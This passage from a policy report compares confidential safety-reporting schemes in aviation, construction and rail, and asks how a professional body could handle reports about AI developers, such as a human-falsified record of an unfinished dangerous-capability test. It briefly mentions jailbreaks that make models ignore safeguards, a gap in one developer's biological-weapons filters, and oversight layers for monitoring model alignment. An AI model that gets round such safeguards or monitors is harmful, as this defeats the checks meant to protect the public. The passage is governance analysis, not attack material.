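In the case of the unfinished AI test, immunity on these terms would cover a colleague who marked the test complete because the form had no other option, but not a manager who knowingly ordered a false record. It would do little for the evaluator, who broke no rule and fears the employer rather than a regulator. The FAA's immunity applies only to its own penalties and does not stop an airline from dismissing a pilot.

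NASA's smaller scheme for American railways, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, comes closer to what the evaluator needs. NASA lists protection from action by an employer among the benefits for reporters, apparently because each participating railway signs an agreement with the Federal Railroad Administration. The weakness is that the scheme covers only railways that agree to join.

### Why report counts are not accident rates

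By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million aviation reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. The number of reports does not measure how dangerous flying is. The scheme averaged about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 in 2023, but American flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. Reports fell 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic reduced air traffic.

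As with company hotlines, the counts depend on several things besides the number of problems:

- **Who reports.** Immunity gives someone who broke a rule more reason to file than someone who noticed a faded sign.
- **How reports arrive.** On NASA's 2025 estimates, airlines would forward about 107,100 of 126,000 aviation reports a year, or 85%, from their own internal systems. If another large airline connected its system, the count would jump without any change in safety.
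- **What counts as one report.** Two pilots and a controller may all describe the same event. NASA combines their reports in its database but counts each one when it arrives.
- **What the scheme leaves out.** ASRS does not collect reports of accidents, so its figures could not give an accident rate even if everyone reported everything else.

An accident rate also needs a count of flights or flying hours to divide by. ASRS is better at showing that a hazard exists, and a single report can be enough to do that. One pilot's account of a confusing chart is useful even if nobody knows how many other pilots misread it.

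The large share of forwarded reports also affects which lessons from ASRS apply to an AI scheme. An airline that forwards a report has already received it, so most of the workers who filed these reports were not hiding the event from their employer. The roughly 18,900 reports that people were expected to send directly are a better guide to the demand for an outside channel, though some of them come from private pilots who have no employer to fear.

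### CROSS: a scheme that engineering institutions own

CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures) comes closest to a reporting scheme run by a professional body. The Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) and the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) own equal shares in the company behind it, according to ICE's *Help CROSS to create a safer built environment*. The two institutions set up a joint safety committee in 1976, after failures that included the partial collapse of Ronan Point, a London tower block that had been open for two months. Hansford, ICE's director of engineering knowledge, traces CROSS to a 1998 survey in which readers of *New Civil Engineer* overwhelmingly supported anonymised reporting. CROSS opened in 2005, modelled on NASA's scheme.

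A CROSS report goes through about 72 steps before publication. Neil Gibbins and Peter Wilkinson described the main ones in Fire Science Show's *CROSS UK with Neil Gibbins and Peter Wilkinson* (2024). They are the two "designated persons" who handle fire reports, and only they see those reports in their original form or know who sent them.

CROSS refuses anonymous reports because the designated persons want to check that the reporter is genuine. Knowing the name also helps them judge motives. A concrete company might want to attack the timber industry, for instance, and Gibbins said that with some reports "they would say that, wouldn't they". The designated persons can discount such a report or question the reporter. AI companies compete at least as fiercely, so this kind of abuse would be harder to spot if the people running a scheme never learned who the reporters were.

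The designated persons then remove the names of people, organisations, projects and products, and any details that would identify the building. They may also replace photographs with drawings. The report goes to an expert panel only after this. The fire panel, which had about 20 volunteer members in 2024, comments in two rounds. The engineering institutions appoint the panels, and the Institution of Fire Engineers chooses the fire experts (Gibbins, 2021, *Sharing structural and fire safety intelligence*).

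This order protects the reporter from the experts as well as from the public. In a small profession, a panel member may well know the building, work for the firm that designed it, or be about to interview the reporter for a job. But the experts then have to judge a problem without some of the facts.

After the panel, a law firm reviews the text free of charge. The reporter then reads the final version and can object to how CROSS has interpreted the account, a step IStructE describes as giving approval to publish. This is a sensible safeguard because the reporter is more likely than any editor to notice a harmless-looking detail that colleagues would recognise. Shortly after publication, CROSS deletes all information linking the reporter to the report.

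The published text can still be quite specific. *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) describes a report about a house where designers had modelled brick or block walls as slim concrete ones. The software therefore treated the walls as stiff beams, the builders put in less than half the reinforcement that the floor slab needed, and the slab cracked. An engineer can learn what to check from this account without knowing where the house is.

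De-identification works well here because Britain has many houses. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so an equally specific account of a test might identify the company.

Removing names can also leave an organisation open to criticism it cannot answer. When a report on fire tests for steel-framed walls mentioned guidance from the Steel Construction Institute, CROSS approached the institute and published its response next to the report. An unnamed AI developer could not reply publicly in the same way without revealing that the report was about it.

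### Money and the "new era"

CROSS costs about £750,000 a year to run, according to Hazards Forum's *Engineered Systems Special Interest Group* (2025). The two institutions originally paid for most of it, with a small contribution from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. After the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, the government paid for CROSS to expand into fire safety. In 2026, CROSS listed the two institutions and the Building Safety Regulator as its funders.

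Small schemes cost much more per report. NASA spends about $3 million a year on each of its schemes, or roughly $24 per aviation report and $750 per railway report, because the railway scheme receives only about 4,000 reports a year. CROSS has averaged about 50 reports a year since it began. At that rate, its current budget comes to about £15,000 per report, even with unpaid experts and lawyers. Some of the money pays for alerts and newsletters, so processing a report costs less than these figures.

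*A new era for CROSS-UK and confidential safety reporting* (Livesey, 2025) marked the scheme's 20th anniversary. The Building Safety Act 2022 provides for a voluntary reporting system independent of both the regulator and the government. CROSS had run that system on an interim basis since April 2023, and in 2025 it won a competitive tender to continue until at least 2028 (ICE, *CROSS UK named as the official voluntary occurrence reporting system*).

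CROSS now has an official role, and a regulator controls when that role ends. Nothing in the announcement suggests that CROSS changed who sees a reporter's name. NASA has worked under a similar arrangement for 50 years, in which the regulator pays and NASA holds the names. A professional body for AI could accept a regulator's money on the same terms, though it would need to plan for losing the contract.

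### CIRAS: hiding the reporter but not the concern

NASA and CROSS share lessons with a whole industry, whereas CIRAS takes each concern to the company that can deal with it. The scheme has operated since 1996 and serves the staff of 1,900 member companies, according to CIRAS's *What is confidentiality and why is it important*. Members of the public cannot use it.

A worker who contacts CIRAS speaks to an analyst on a three-person team, and only that team learns the worker's identity. The analyst asks detailed questions to find anything that might identify the worker, then writes an account for the company. The account never includes a job title, and it mentions a location only if enough people work there. If the worker sends photographs, CIRAS forwards screenshots under new file names so that the company cannot trace the originals.

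Analysts also ask whether the worker has already complained elsewhere, and in what words, so that they can phrase the new account differently. This helps protect the many whistleblowers who first report inside their organisation, but their employer may still recognise the complaint from its subject.

The company sends its answer to CIRAS, which passes it to the worker and invites comment. When the case closes, CIRAS destroys the identifying details. CIRAS's *Difference confidential vs anonymous reporting* points out that anonymous reporters miss this exchange. They never find out what happened and cannot question the company's reply.

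The three schemes hide different things from different people:

| | ASRS | CROSS | CIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the reporter's name | NASA staff, until they return the ID strip | Designated persons, until shortly after publication | A three-person team, until the case closes |
| What the employer learns | Nothing from NASA directly, though airlines forward most reports themselves | Nothing directly, but it may recognise the published account | The concern, without details that identify the reporter |
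| What the reporter does after filing | May answer an analyst's questions | Reads the text before publication | Receives the company's answer and can comment on it |
| Who receives the lesson | Anyone, through alerts and a public database | Anyone, through the CROSS website | First of all the company concerned |

CIRAS is the most likely of the three to get a particular problem fixed, such as a broken signal or an unfinished test. But as soon as the company receives the concern, it knows that somebody reported it, and in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model that knowledge makes a manager's threats effective. CIRAS relies on the workforce being large enough that the company can't tell who reported the concern. It does not take a concern forward if it cannot guarantee confidentiality, so it would probably turn away an evaluator if only five people knew about the unfinished test.

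CROSS could accept the same report because it does not have to contact the company. It could tell the industry that forms with no box for "incomplete" produce false records. But nobody would rerun the evaluator's test unless the company recognised itself in what CROSS published and chose to act.

### Legal privilege for a scheme's records

Someone suing a company may ask a court to order a reporting scheme to hand over its files. Legal privilege, a rule that keeps certain records out of legal proceedings, blocks such a request, but a promise of confidentiality might not.

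American health care has a privilege of this kind under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals and other providers report errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, a federally recognised body that analyses the reports and helps providers learn from them. NPRQI, a project to improve emergency care for children, works with one of these organisations and says this creates a non-punitive environment in which safety data cannot be used against providers.

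OpenJurist's *Part C* reproduces the exceptions to this privilege. Prosecutors can use a record in a criminal case, but only after a judge has examined it in private and found that it contains evidence of a crime, that it matters to the case, and that nobody could reasonably get the evidence elsewhere. An identifiable record can also be disclosed if every provider named in it agrees.

A patient safety organisation can share lessons more freely once it has de-identified them. Cook's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act (PSQIA) Expert Determination* describes two ways to meet the federal standard for doing so. The organisation can remove a fixed set of details, which may also remove useful information, or have a qualified expert determine, by accepted statistical methods, that the risk of identification is very low.

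Companies could use privilege to hide evidence, for example by sending their worst test results to a scheme during an investigation and then claiming that the results were privileged. The American law limits this danger by excluding a patient's original medical record, which courts can still obtain. A similar law for AI could protect the evaluator's account and the scheme's analysis of it, while leaving the company's own test log open to regulators.

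Schemes without such a law have to rely on keeping as little identifying information as possible. NASA cites two exemptions from the US freedom of information law that protect personal details, but destroying the original reports is a stronger defence. CROSS also deletes names, but only after publication, and Gibbins and Wilkinson say the process takes quite some time. A court order during those weeks or months could presumably still force CROSS to disclose the name.

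### Crimes and urgent dangers

None of the three schemes is designed for serious wrongdoing. NASA's scheme excludes criminal events, and the FAA gives no immunity for them. CROSS is "not a whistleblowing platform", according to the Hazards Forum record, and directs whistleblowers to regulators. Part of its lawyers' job is to keep published reports from interfering with prosecutions. CIRAS suggests a whistleblowing service or another channel inside the company if a concern is really about one person's conduct.

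This makes the schemes easier for companies to accept. It also means that an evaluator whose manager deliberately falsified a test record would probably end up going back to a regulator and relying on whistleblower law for protection.

Urgent dangers are also difficult for these schemes because careful de-identification takes time. NASA's scheme is the quickest. Two analysts see every report within five working days and can send an alert before the full analysis. CIRAS redirects people whose concern needs immediate action. IStructE tells engineers to raise an urgent danger with the organisation responsible and, where relevant, their own manager. If that fails, it advises them to go to the regulator and consider whether they need to give their name.

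This is good advice for an engineer worried about a cracked beam in someone else's building, but an AI evaluator who feared retaliation would have to give up secrecy when the report mattered most, perhaps a few days before a model's release. It is also unclear what a designated person would do if a reporter described a building about to collapse and refused to contact the regulator. CROSS says it cannot intervene in particular projects, but few engineers would feel able to do nothing more.

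British building law partly addresses the problem with a separate, compulsory channel. Those responsible for high-rise residential buildings must tell the regulator about structural or fire safety incidents that could kill or injure a significant number of people if left unfixed. *CROSS update* (Soane, 2023) puts all other safety matters within the scope of CROSS. The voluntary scheme can therefore work slowly without being the only protection against a disaster. California's SB 53 already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, so a voluntary AI scheme could similarly concentrate on near misses.

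### How well the schemes work

NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents a reporting scheme has prevented. In 2025 it asked for public comments on continuing its two schemes and received 640, which it summarised as overwhelmingly supportive. This shows that users value the schemes, although people with no interest in them were unlikely to write.

CIRAS says it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. It would probably know if its own staff had leaked a name, but not if a manager had guessed one correctly and kept quiet. It also turns away the cases in which reporters are most likely to be identified, which helps its record. An AI scheme that did the same would lose many reports from small specialist teams.

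Under-reporting is easier to see at CROSS. In 2023 NASA received 1,000 reports in less than three working days, while CROSS took more than a decade to reach that number. Livesey (2023), in *Safety reports stress need for cultural change*, counted just over 100 new reports in the two years after the scheme's relaunch in March 2021, a third of them about fire. He acknowledges that people must know about CROSS and trust it before they will report, and that its newsletter reaches only a small part of the industry. NASA probably receives more reports mainly because its reporters can get immunity and companies forward reports to it, whereas CROSS offers no immunity and has few reports forwarded by companies.

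People may also stop reporting if they hear nothing back. CIRAS's *Frontline Matters issue 1* quotes a finding that 80% of managers, but only 33% of frontline staff, said they got good feedback when they reported a safety concern. The exact figures are uncertain without details of the survey, but such a large gap suggests managers are poor judges of how well a reporting system works for everyone else.

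It is harder to tell whether anyone acts on what the schemes publish. Livesey observed in 2025 that the same themes had recurred through 20 years of CROSS reports, including poor checking, poor communication and gaps in competence. Perhaps each new generation of engineers makes these mistakes and would make more without CROSS. Another explanation may be that the people who most need safety newsletters don't read them.

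Readers can also misunderstand a report. After CROSS warned that tall cross-laminated timber buildings might collapse in a fire, some comments on its website showed that people had misunderstood the warning. Gibbins found them chilling, and CROSS issued a separate safety alert to make the message clearer.

### Grenfell Tower and the Luton car park

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London on 14 June 2017 spread up the outside of the building through combustible cladding and killed 72 people. CROSS had been collecting reports on structural safety for 12 years by then. Gibbins writes that it also received some fire reports, but generally where fire and structure overlapped. Its structural reports had regularly covered unsafe balconies since 2005.

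Grenfell therefore fell outside what the scheme covered. There is no evidence that CROSS ignored a warning about the cladding. The head of the Institution of Fire Engineers says that the fire sector had never had a scheme like it. Designing Buildings' *Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures UK* records that Dame Judith Hackitt's review of building regulations after the disaster recommended that CROSS cover all engineering safety concerns, with a formal review at least once a year.

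Gibbins has suggested that the disaster might not have happened if CROSS had been open to fire engineers and one of them had questioned the cladding. This is speculation, and his own account gives reason to doubt it. Similar cladding had already burned in the Middle East and elsewhere, and he says that people in Britain had considered the danger but not reacted to it, so a confidential report would have added another warning to those they already had.

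In a later case, a warning had little effect. A fire in a multi-storey car park in Liverpool in 2017 destroyed many cars and badly damaged the structure. In February 2018 CROSS published an alert telling owners and designers to consider how such fires could affect lives and property. In October 2020 a reporter complained to CROSS that the industry was reluctant to learn from the fire. Three years later, a car park at Luton Airport that had been designed and built after the Liverpool fire also caught fire. Nobody died, but several firefighters were injured, and the airport lost the car park and closed for nearly a day. According to Wilkinson, the building had met the regulations, but its designers had not applied the lessons from Liverpool. By April 2024, the standards for car parks had not changed.

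## How reports become changes to standards

A reporting scheme can warn people about a danger, as CROSS did with car park fires, but somebody else usually has to change the standard. A better-documented success comes from medicine, where reports of mistakes led a manufacturer to rename a drug.

### Brintellix and Brilinta

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an antidepressant called Brintellix in September 2013. Pharmacies already sold Brilinta, which helps prevent blood clots in heart patients. In 2014 the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit that collects reports of medication errors, received reports that people were confusing the two.

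Pharmacy Times' *Brand Name Confusion* describes one of these reports. A family doctor typed the first few letters of Brintellix into a prescribing system and selected Brilinta by mistake. The patient collected the wrong drug and noticed the error when she read the leaflet at home. The published account names both drugs but not the doctor, the patient or the pharmacy.

The reports had a common cause. According to Pharmacy Times' *Brintellix Changed to Trintellix to Curb Brand Name Confusion With Brilinta*, doctors and pharmacists often typed B-R-I and picked the first drug that appeared. The FDA checks proposed names for this kind of similarity before it approves a drug, so its reviewers presumably thought the two names were different enough.

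The FDA issued a public warning in July 2015 after receiving 50 reports of confusion between the antidepressant Brintellix and another drug, Brilinta (Mezher, 2015, *FDA: Brand Name Confusion Led to Dozens of Medication Errors*). The mix-ups continued, so the FDA worked with the manufacturer, Takeda, to change the antidepressant's name to Trintellix. The FDA approved the new name in May 2016, ten months after the warning and 32 months after the drug's approval (Sentinel Initiative, *Brintellix (Vortioxetine) and Brilinta (Ticagrelor) & Medication Errors*).

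This is strong evidence that reports caused a change, because the FDA itself gives them as the reason. Pharmacy Times' *5 Notable Drug Name Changes* describes another such case, in which the Alzheimer's drug Reminyl became Razadyne in 2005, after pharmacists or doctors had confused it with a diabetes drug and two patients had died.

A drug name is unusually easy to fix, though, because one company owned it, one agency had to approve it, and each report pointed to the same cause. If several AI companies record unfinished tests as complete, nobody has similar authority to change all their test forms.

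### Construction fixings

In construction, it is harder to show that reports led to a new standard. CROSS newsletters have described failures of fixings, the bolts and anchors that attach things like ceilings and cladding to a building. An early newsletter covered failures of "blind bolts", and a later one covered four ceilings that fell because their fixings failed.

In September 2008, the engineering institutions' joint safety committee, SCOSS, published an alert, *The Selection and Installation of Construction Fixings*. It drew on the confidential reports and two public disasters, a fatal ceiling collapse in Boston's "Big Dig" road tunnels and the collapse of a Swiss swimming pool roof. It also cited a trade association's finding that builders often changed the specified fixings without authority. SCOSS recommended making named people responsible for choosing fixings, supervising their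 installation and testing them. It also recommended that anyone who changed a fixing should take as much care as the original designer.

BSI, the UK's national standards body, published a standard on the same subject in 2012. Committee B/514 is responsible for the amended version, *Code of practice for the selection and installation of post-installed anchors* (2021). The standard gives recommendations to groups including designers, manufacturers, installers and testers.

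The subject and timing suggest that CROSS reports may have helped, but fixing suppliers had called for a code of practice in May 2008, four months before the alert, so BSI might have written one anyway. Soane (2015), *Cross-Confidential Reporting on Structural Safety*, makes a more modest claim that is easier to accept. Soane, then the scheme's director, lists fixings among the trends in its reports and says that most of the events would otherwise have gone unpublished. Publishing them lets standards committees learn from failures they might not otherwise have heard about.

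The new standard gained more force when a large customer adopted it. After fixings failed in the Balcombe railway tunnel, Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, told its designers that chemical fixings should comply with the standard, according to a document published by the rail regulator, ORR. Large customers of AI companies could also give a voluntary AI standard more force by writing it into their contracts.

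### Claims of influence

IStructE says that trends in CROSS reports led to guidance from CIRIA, a construction research association, and others. International Fire and Safety Journal's *CROSS UK marks 20 years of confidential safety reporting* repeats CROSS's statement that its reports have contributed to policy and regulatory standards. Neither source links a particular clause to specific reports. Both claims may well be true, but they come from organisations with an interest in the scheme's success.

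Even a warning can take years. CROSS began receiving reports about balconies in 2005 but did not publish a safety alert about them until February 2022. Livesey says that CROSS issues an alert when it gets "a rash of reports" on one concern, which leaves a lot to judgement.

| Case | Pattern in the reports | Who acted | Result | Time taken | Evidence that reports caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
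| Brintellix | People typed the first letters and chose the wrong drug | FDA and Takeda | New drug name | 32 months from the drug's approval | Strong: the FDA says so |
| Construction fixings | Poor selection, installation and control of changes | BSI | New code of practice | About four years from the alert | Weak: the subject and timing fit |
| Balconies | Overloading, failed barriers, decay and fire risk | CROSS | Safety alert, not a new standard | About 17 years from the first reports | Strong for the alert |

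Aviation has a faster route for small corrections. One report to NASA was enough for the FAA to correct the holding-pattern chart, because anyone could check the mistake. However, that correction changed an official chart and not a rule.

Some reports are about the guidance itself. One report to CROSS pointed out that a tall timber building could follow the official fire guidance for England and still break the building regulations, because the guidance covers only common types of building. Livesey writes that readers' reactions suggested many designers had not understood this. Another report questioned fire tests that heat a wall from one side when a real fire could heat it from both. IStructE's page for *CROSS at 20* (2026) links to a September 2026 report about a possible error in a worked example for designing crane bases.

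Reports like these are especially useful to a standards committee because they describe problems that punishing somebody would not solve. A report that an AI test form has no box for "incomplete" is useful for the same reason.

### From a report to a clause

Suppose a professional body receives three reports, from three AI companies, that somebody recorded an unfinished dangerous-capability test as complete. It could turn them into a change to a standard in six steps:

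1. **Group the reports.** The staff sort them by what went wrong and leave the companies' names out of the working file.
2. **Look for a shared cause.** They ask what would have prevented each false record. At two companies the form had no box for "incomplete". At the third a manager ordered the false entry, which a better form would not have prevented.
3. **Check the cause without naming a source.** They ask every developer, including those nobody has reported, for a blank copy of its test form. A blank form contains no secrets about a model, and a request that goes to everyone does not reveal who complained.
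4. **Draft a clause.** It might read: "The record of a required test shall state how much of the test ran and, if it stopped early, who stopped it and why."
5. **Consult.** A company might object that it sometimes stops a test because the model has already shown the dangerous capability. The committee could then add this as an acceptable reason, as long as the company treats the model as dangerous.
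6. **Revise.** Later reports show whether people follow the clause and whether it has caused new problems.

A professional body that receives reports can also look for evidence elsewhere. For example, after the FDA warned that the antidepressant Brintellix was being confused with the anti-clotting drug Brilinta, it studied whether Sentinel, its system for monitoring the safety of medicines, could detect the same errors. An AI equivalent might be for an auditor to sample test logs from several companies.

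The professional body can carry out the first three steps itself, but a formal standard then has to go through the standards organisation's own process. BSI divides its process into proposal, drafting, public comment, comment resolution, approval and publication. BSI can also revise a standard after publication. It amended the fixings code in 2021 and has since proposed a further revision.

Public comment puts confidentiality at risk, because committee members will ask why a clause is necessary, and many of them may work for the companies concerned. The professional body can answer with the number of companies whose forms have the fault, which it learned from the blank forms, and keep the original reports out of the discussion.

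### Standards that could receive the findings

A finding about AI could go to several places, and they differ in legal force and speed.

European harmonised standards have the most legal force. European standards organisations write them at the European Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. National bodies such as BSI send experts to the drafting committees, so a professional body could work through its national committee. But the standards now in preparation mainly concern high-risk systems rather than the most capable general-purpose models, so they could include a clause on keeping honest test records but probably not one on testing models for biological-weapons risks.

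ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Companies can pay an independent auditor to certify that they follow it. It covers internal audits, the correction of failures, and a process for staff to report concerns, so a clause on unfinished tests would fit. ISO normally reviews a standard at least every five years, so 2028 is a reasonable target for adding the clause. Certification would not show whether a company had chosen the right tests.

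The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST can add guidance on a particular subject without rewriting the whole framework, as it did for generative AI in 2024. This is probably a quicker way to publish a recommendation, but companies can ignore the recommendation unless a law or contract requires them to follow it.

### The White House Accord

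The companies' own standards may offer the earliest opportunity. On 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
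- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The accord had no deadlines at first. In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they also promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

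The contents of the minimum standards are still partly open. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report, says the "key areas" that the controls must monitor are not yet fully defined. A professional body could therefore still make a proposal, but it would have no AI reporting scheme to supply the evidence and less than two months, whereas even the Brintellix change took ten months after the FDA's warning.

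Changes to standards could start with incidents that are already public, such as the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters. A company could adopt a minimum rule that nobody can switch off a safeguard without creating a record that someone else reviews. Findings from confidential reports would be more likely to influence a later revision, which may happen because the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

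The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it "morally binding". A clause could still become enforceable in California if a large developer copied it into the published framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. Companies know this and might keep the most demanding clauses in internal documents.

The administration's AI task force has 120 days from 15 October, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It has asked the president's science advisers for a report that will cover "model control and accountability", and a professional body could send the advisers evidence. The task force's chair may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). That organisation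 would be an obvious recipient for findings, but companies that have broken safety standards might then help to write them.

### Reputational risk

Publishing a finding can hurt people who did nothing wrong. If a professional body announces that one of six companies falsified a safety test, customers may become suspicious of all six. The five innocent companies then have a good reason to deny it publicly, and once they all have, everybody knows which company the finding is about.

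Bad publicity gives the company a stronger motive to find out who talked. Colleagues who own shares may also blame whoever they suspect. An evaluator who only wanted a form changed could become the presumed source of a scandal.

The professional body also risks its own reputation. If it publishes a false accusation, the company may sue and later reports will seem less credible. If it says very little, people who submit reports may think it is protecting the companies, particularly if those companies fund the scheme or employ many of the body's members. CROSS reduces the first risk by having experts and lawyers review its reports, but such review does not reduce the second.

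### Publishing the lesson without the company

Pooling combines reports from several companies into one finding. A finding such as "four of the six developers use a form that cannot record an unfinished test" avoids embarrassing any one company and gives a standards committee better evidence than a single company's mistake would.

With a minimum number, the scheme publishes a problem only after enough companies have reported it. This can suppress real findings. Suppose all six companies use the faulty form, and each has an independent 30% chance of producing a report in a given year. The scheme has an 88% chance of receiving a report from at least one company, but only a 26% chance of receiving reports from three or more. If it required reports from three, it would usually publish nothing that year, even though all six had the problem.

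Asking companies for their blank forms mostly solves this. One report justifies asking all six, and the minimum can then apply to the number of companies with a faulty form instead of the number with a reporter. This works less well for misconduct that doesn't show up in any document a company would willingly share.

Delaying publication makes it harder to connect a finding with a recent test, meeting or resignation. Delay suits faults in procedures, since a bad form will probably still be in use a year later, but it is a poor choice for a dangerous model that people are using now. Patients could still receive the wrong drug during the 32 months before the FDA approved a new name for Brintellix, and withholding a warning to protect somebody's identity would have left them more exposed.

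The safest choice is often to publish the cause without the event. For example, the professional body could recommend that test records state how much of the test ran, without mentioning that anyone had falsified a record. But readers may find such advice dull and ignore it. The fixings alert offers a good solution, because SCOSS used the disasters in Boston and Switzerland to show how serious the danger was and kept the buildings in the confidential reports anonymous. An AI alert could likewise use Anthropic's public account of its missing filters as the example and anonymized reports as evidence that other companies have similar gaps.

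None of these methods guarantees secrecy in an industry with so few companies. Combining them makes a finding less specific, but a standards committee needs enough detail to write a clause that would have prevented the problem.

### Whether to name companies

The main argument for withholding companies' names is that it brings in more reports. A company has less reason to search for a reporter if the report cannot damage its reputation, and it is more likely to answer questions or encourage its staff to take part. NASA and CROSS have both received reports for decades without publishing the names of the organisations involved, though other features of the schemes, such as the immunity for pilots, may explain this.

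The Brintellix case complicates the argument, because people kept reporting errors after the FDA named both drugs in July 2015. But most of these reporters were outside the drug companies, so bad publicity for Takeda would not have put their jobs at risk, whereas an evaluator who reports their own employer may be risking theirs.

Secrecy could even discourage some reporters, since many of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study had doubted that anyone would act. An employee who wants the company held responsible may see little point in a scheme that never names it. Withholding names probably increases the number of reports overall, given how much AI employees have to lose, but nobody knows by how much.

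The strongest argument for naming companies is that secrecy can shelter repeat offenders. Suppose there are ten reports of falsified tests, eight from one company and one each from two others. A committee told only that there were ten reports from three companies might see an industry-wide problem and add a new clause for everyone. The two more careful companies would then do extra paperwork, while the repeat offender, which already breaks the standard knowingly, would ignore the new clause too.

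The public also loses useful information. Customers might avoid a developer that falsifies its tests, investors might question its managers, and lawmakers might decide that voluntary commitments are not enough. People exposed to a technology's risks have a reasonable claim to know who is being careless with it.

A scheme could disclose that most reports came from one company without naming it. This would stop the committee from mistaking one company's violations for a general problem. But the public would try to guess which company it was, so the scheme might prefer to tell only the committee's chair. A scheme could also name any company that fails to fix a problem by a deadline. This would put pressure on the company, but threatening publicity would make the scheme partly an enforcement channel, and companies would treat it as one.

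### A separate enforcement channel

Supporters of secrecy can reply that a reporting channel meant for learning does not need to expose offenders if another channel exists to punish them. Britain's compulsory reports on high-rise buildings complement CROSS in roughly this way, and California's enforcement of SB 53 could do the same for a voluntary AI scheme.

The federal government is adding a channel too. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a vice-chair of the task force, will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification". However, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so it is unclear what would happen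 to a company that kept quiet.

The reply works well for an evaluator willing to use both channels, because the attorney general can investigate the false record while the professional body works on the form. It works badly if the evaluator trusts only the professional body. Its staff might then know that a company had falsified eight tests, but have promised not to tell anyone who could stop it.

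Reports made through an enforcement channel do not necessarily reach the public. California keeps incident reports out of its public records, and authorities usually name a company only if they decide to make a case public, as California did when it sued OpenAI. Risks that break no law may never lead to a public case, since there is no violation to prosecute.

A regulator could close part of this gap by acting on what the scheme publishes. After an alert about unfinished tests, it could demand the test logs of every large developer and identify the offender from its own records. The professional body would not have to hand over a report, and the regulator could name the company using evidence it had gathered itself. The regulator would need the legal power and technical staff to examine the logs. Companies would also notice that alerts led to investigations, and some might stop answering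 the professional body's questions.

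## Whether a report can be kept untraceable

Taking the reporter's name off a report removes only the most obvious clue. The company may still work out who sent it from network and device records, logs of who opened a document, the writing style, or facts that few people knew. Good software can deal with much of the risk from network and device records, but the other three risks are harder to address. Language models have recently made writing style a much bigger risk for people who publish under their own names.

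### Records and logs

An employer can usually see what happens on the computers and networks it provides. If the evaluator opens a reporting site on a work laptop, the company may have a record of the visit even if it cannot read the report. The scheme's server may record each visitor's internet address, and a photograph or document can carry hidden information about the device or account that produced it. A scheme can keep no visitor records, remove hidden information from the files it receives, and tell people to use their own devices away from work.

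Whistleblowers also need to know how many other people could have sent the same report. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) criticises the guides that news organisations publish for sources because none appeared to help people work out who is in this group, called the anonymity set, or find ways to enlarge it.

Document access logs are more dangerous than visitor records because the company owns them and the scheme cannot delete them. A company with good security records who opens each file, and the record for the evaluator's test log may contain only five names. An evaluator who went back to copy the test log after deciding to report would add a new entry at a suspicious time. A scheme can reduce this risk by accepting a description instead of the document, but then its staff cannot check the evidence. Tighter security at AI companies makes the problem worse because fewer people can open each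 file, which leaves fewer possible sources for a report.

### From 240 people to two

Suppose six companies build the most capable models, and each has a 40-person team like the evaluator's. If someone reports only that an AI developer recorded an unfinished safety test as complete, the report could have come from any of 240 people. Each further detail reduces that number. The figures below are made up and assume that whoever reads the report did not already know about the shortcut.

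| Detail added to the report | People who could have sent it | Vaguer version | What the vaguer version costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's name | 40 | "An AI developer" | Nobody can ask the company to rerun the test |
| The month and type of test | 12 | "A dangerous-capability test" | An investigator cannot find the right log |
| The time the test stopped, from the log | 5 | "The test did not finish" | Nobody can tell whether the test missed 5% of its questions or 90% |
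| A message the manager sent to two people | 2 | "A manager knew" | The scheme loses its best evidence that the false record was deliberate |

Leaving out the message raises the number from two to five. Leaving out the stopping time as well raises it to 12, and then removing the month and type of test raises it to 40. Withholding the company's name returns it to the full 240. A learning channel could use the vaguest version, as long as the evaluator also explained that the form had no box for "incomplete", but an enforcement channel would need nearly every detail in the table.

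Unlike other readers, the manager who ordered the shortcut would probably read even the vaguest version and think of the five people who saw the log. Vagueness protects the evaluator from this manager only if the company has cut other tests short. If it has cut three tests short in total, with five different witnesses each time, the anonymity set would be 15 people.

Some people in an anonymity set, the group who could have made the report, are more likely suspects than others. If one person in a set of five had already complained, and a manager thought that person four times as likely to report as each of the others, the manager would put the probability that they made the report at 50% (4 out of 8) instead of 20%.

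### Recognising a writer from one text

Language models can now name the author of many anonymous texts. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing.

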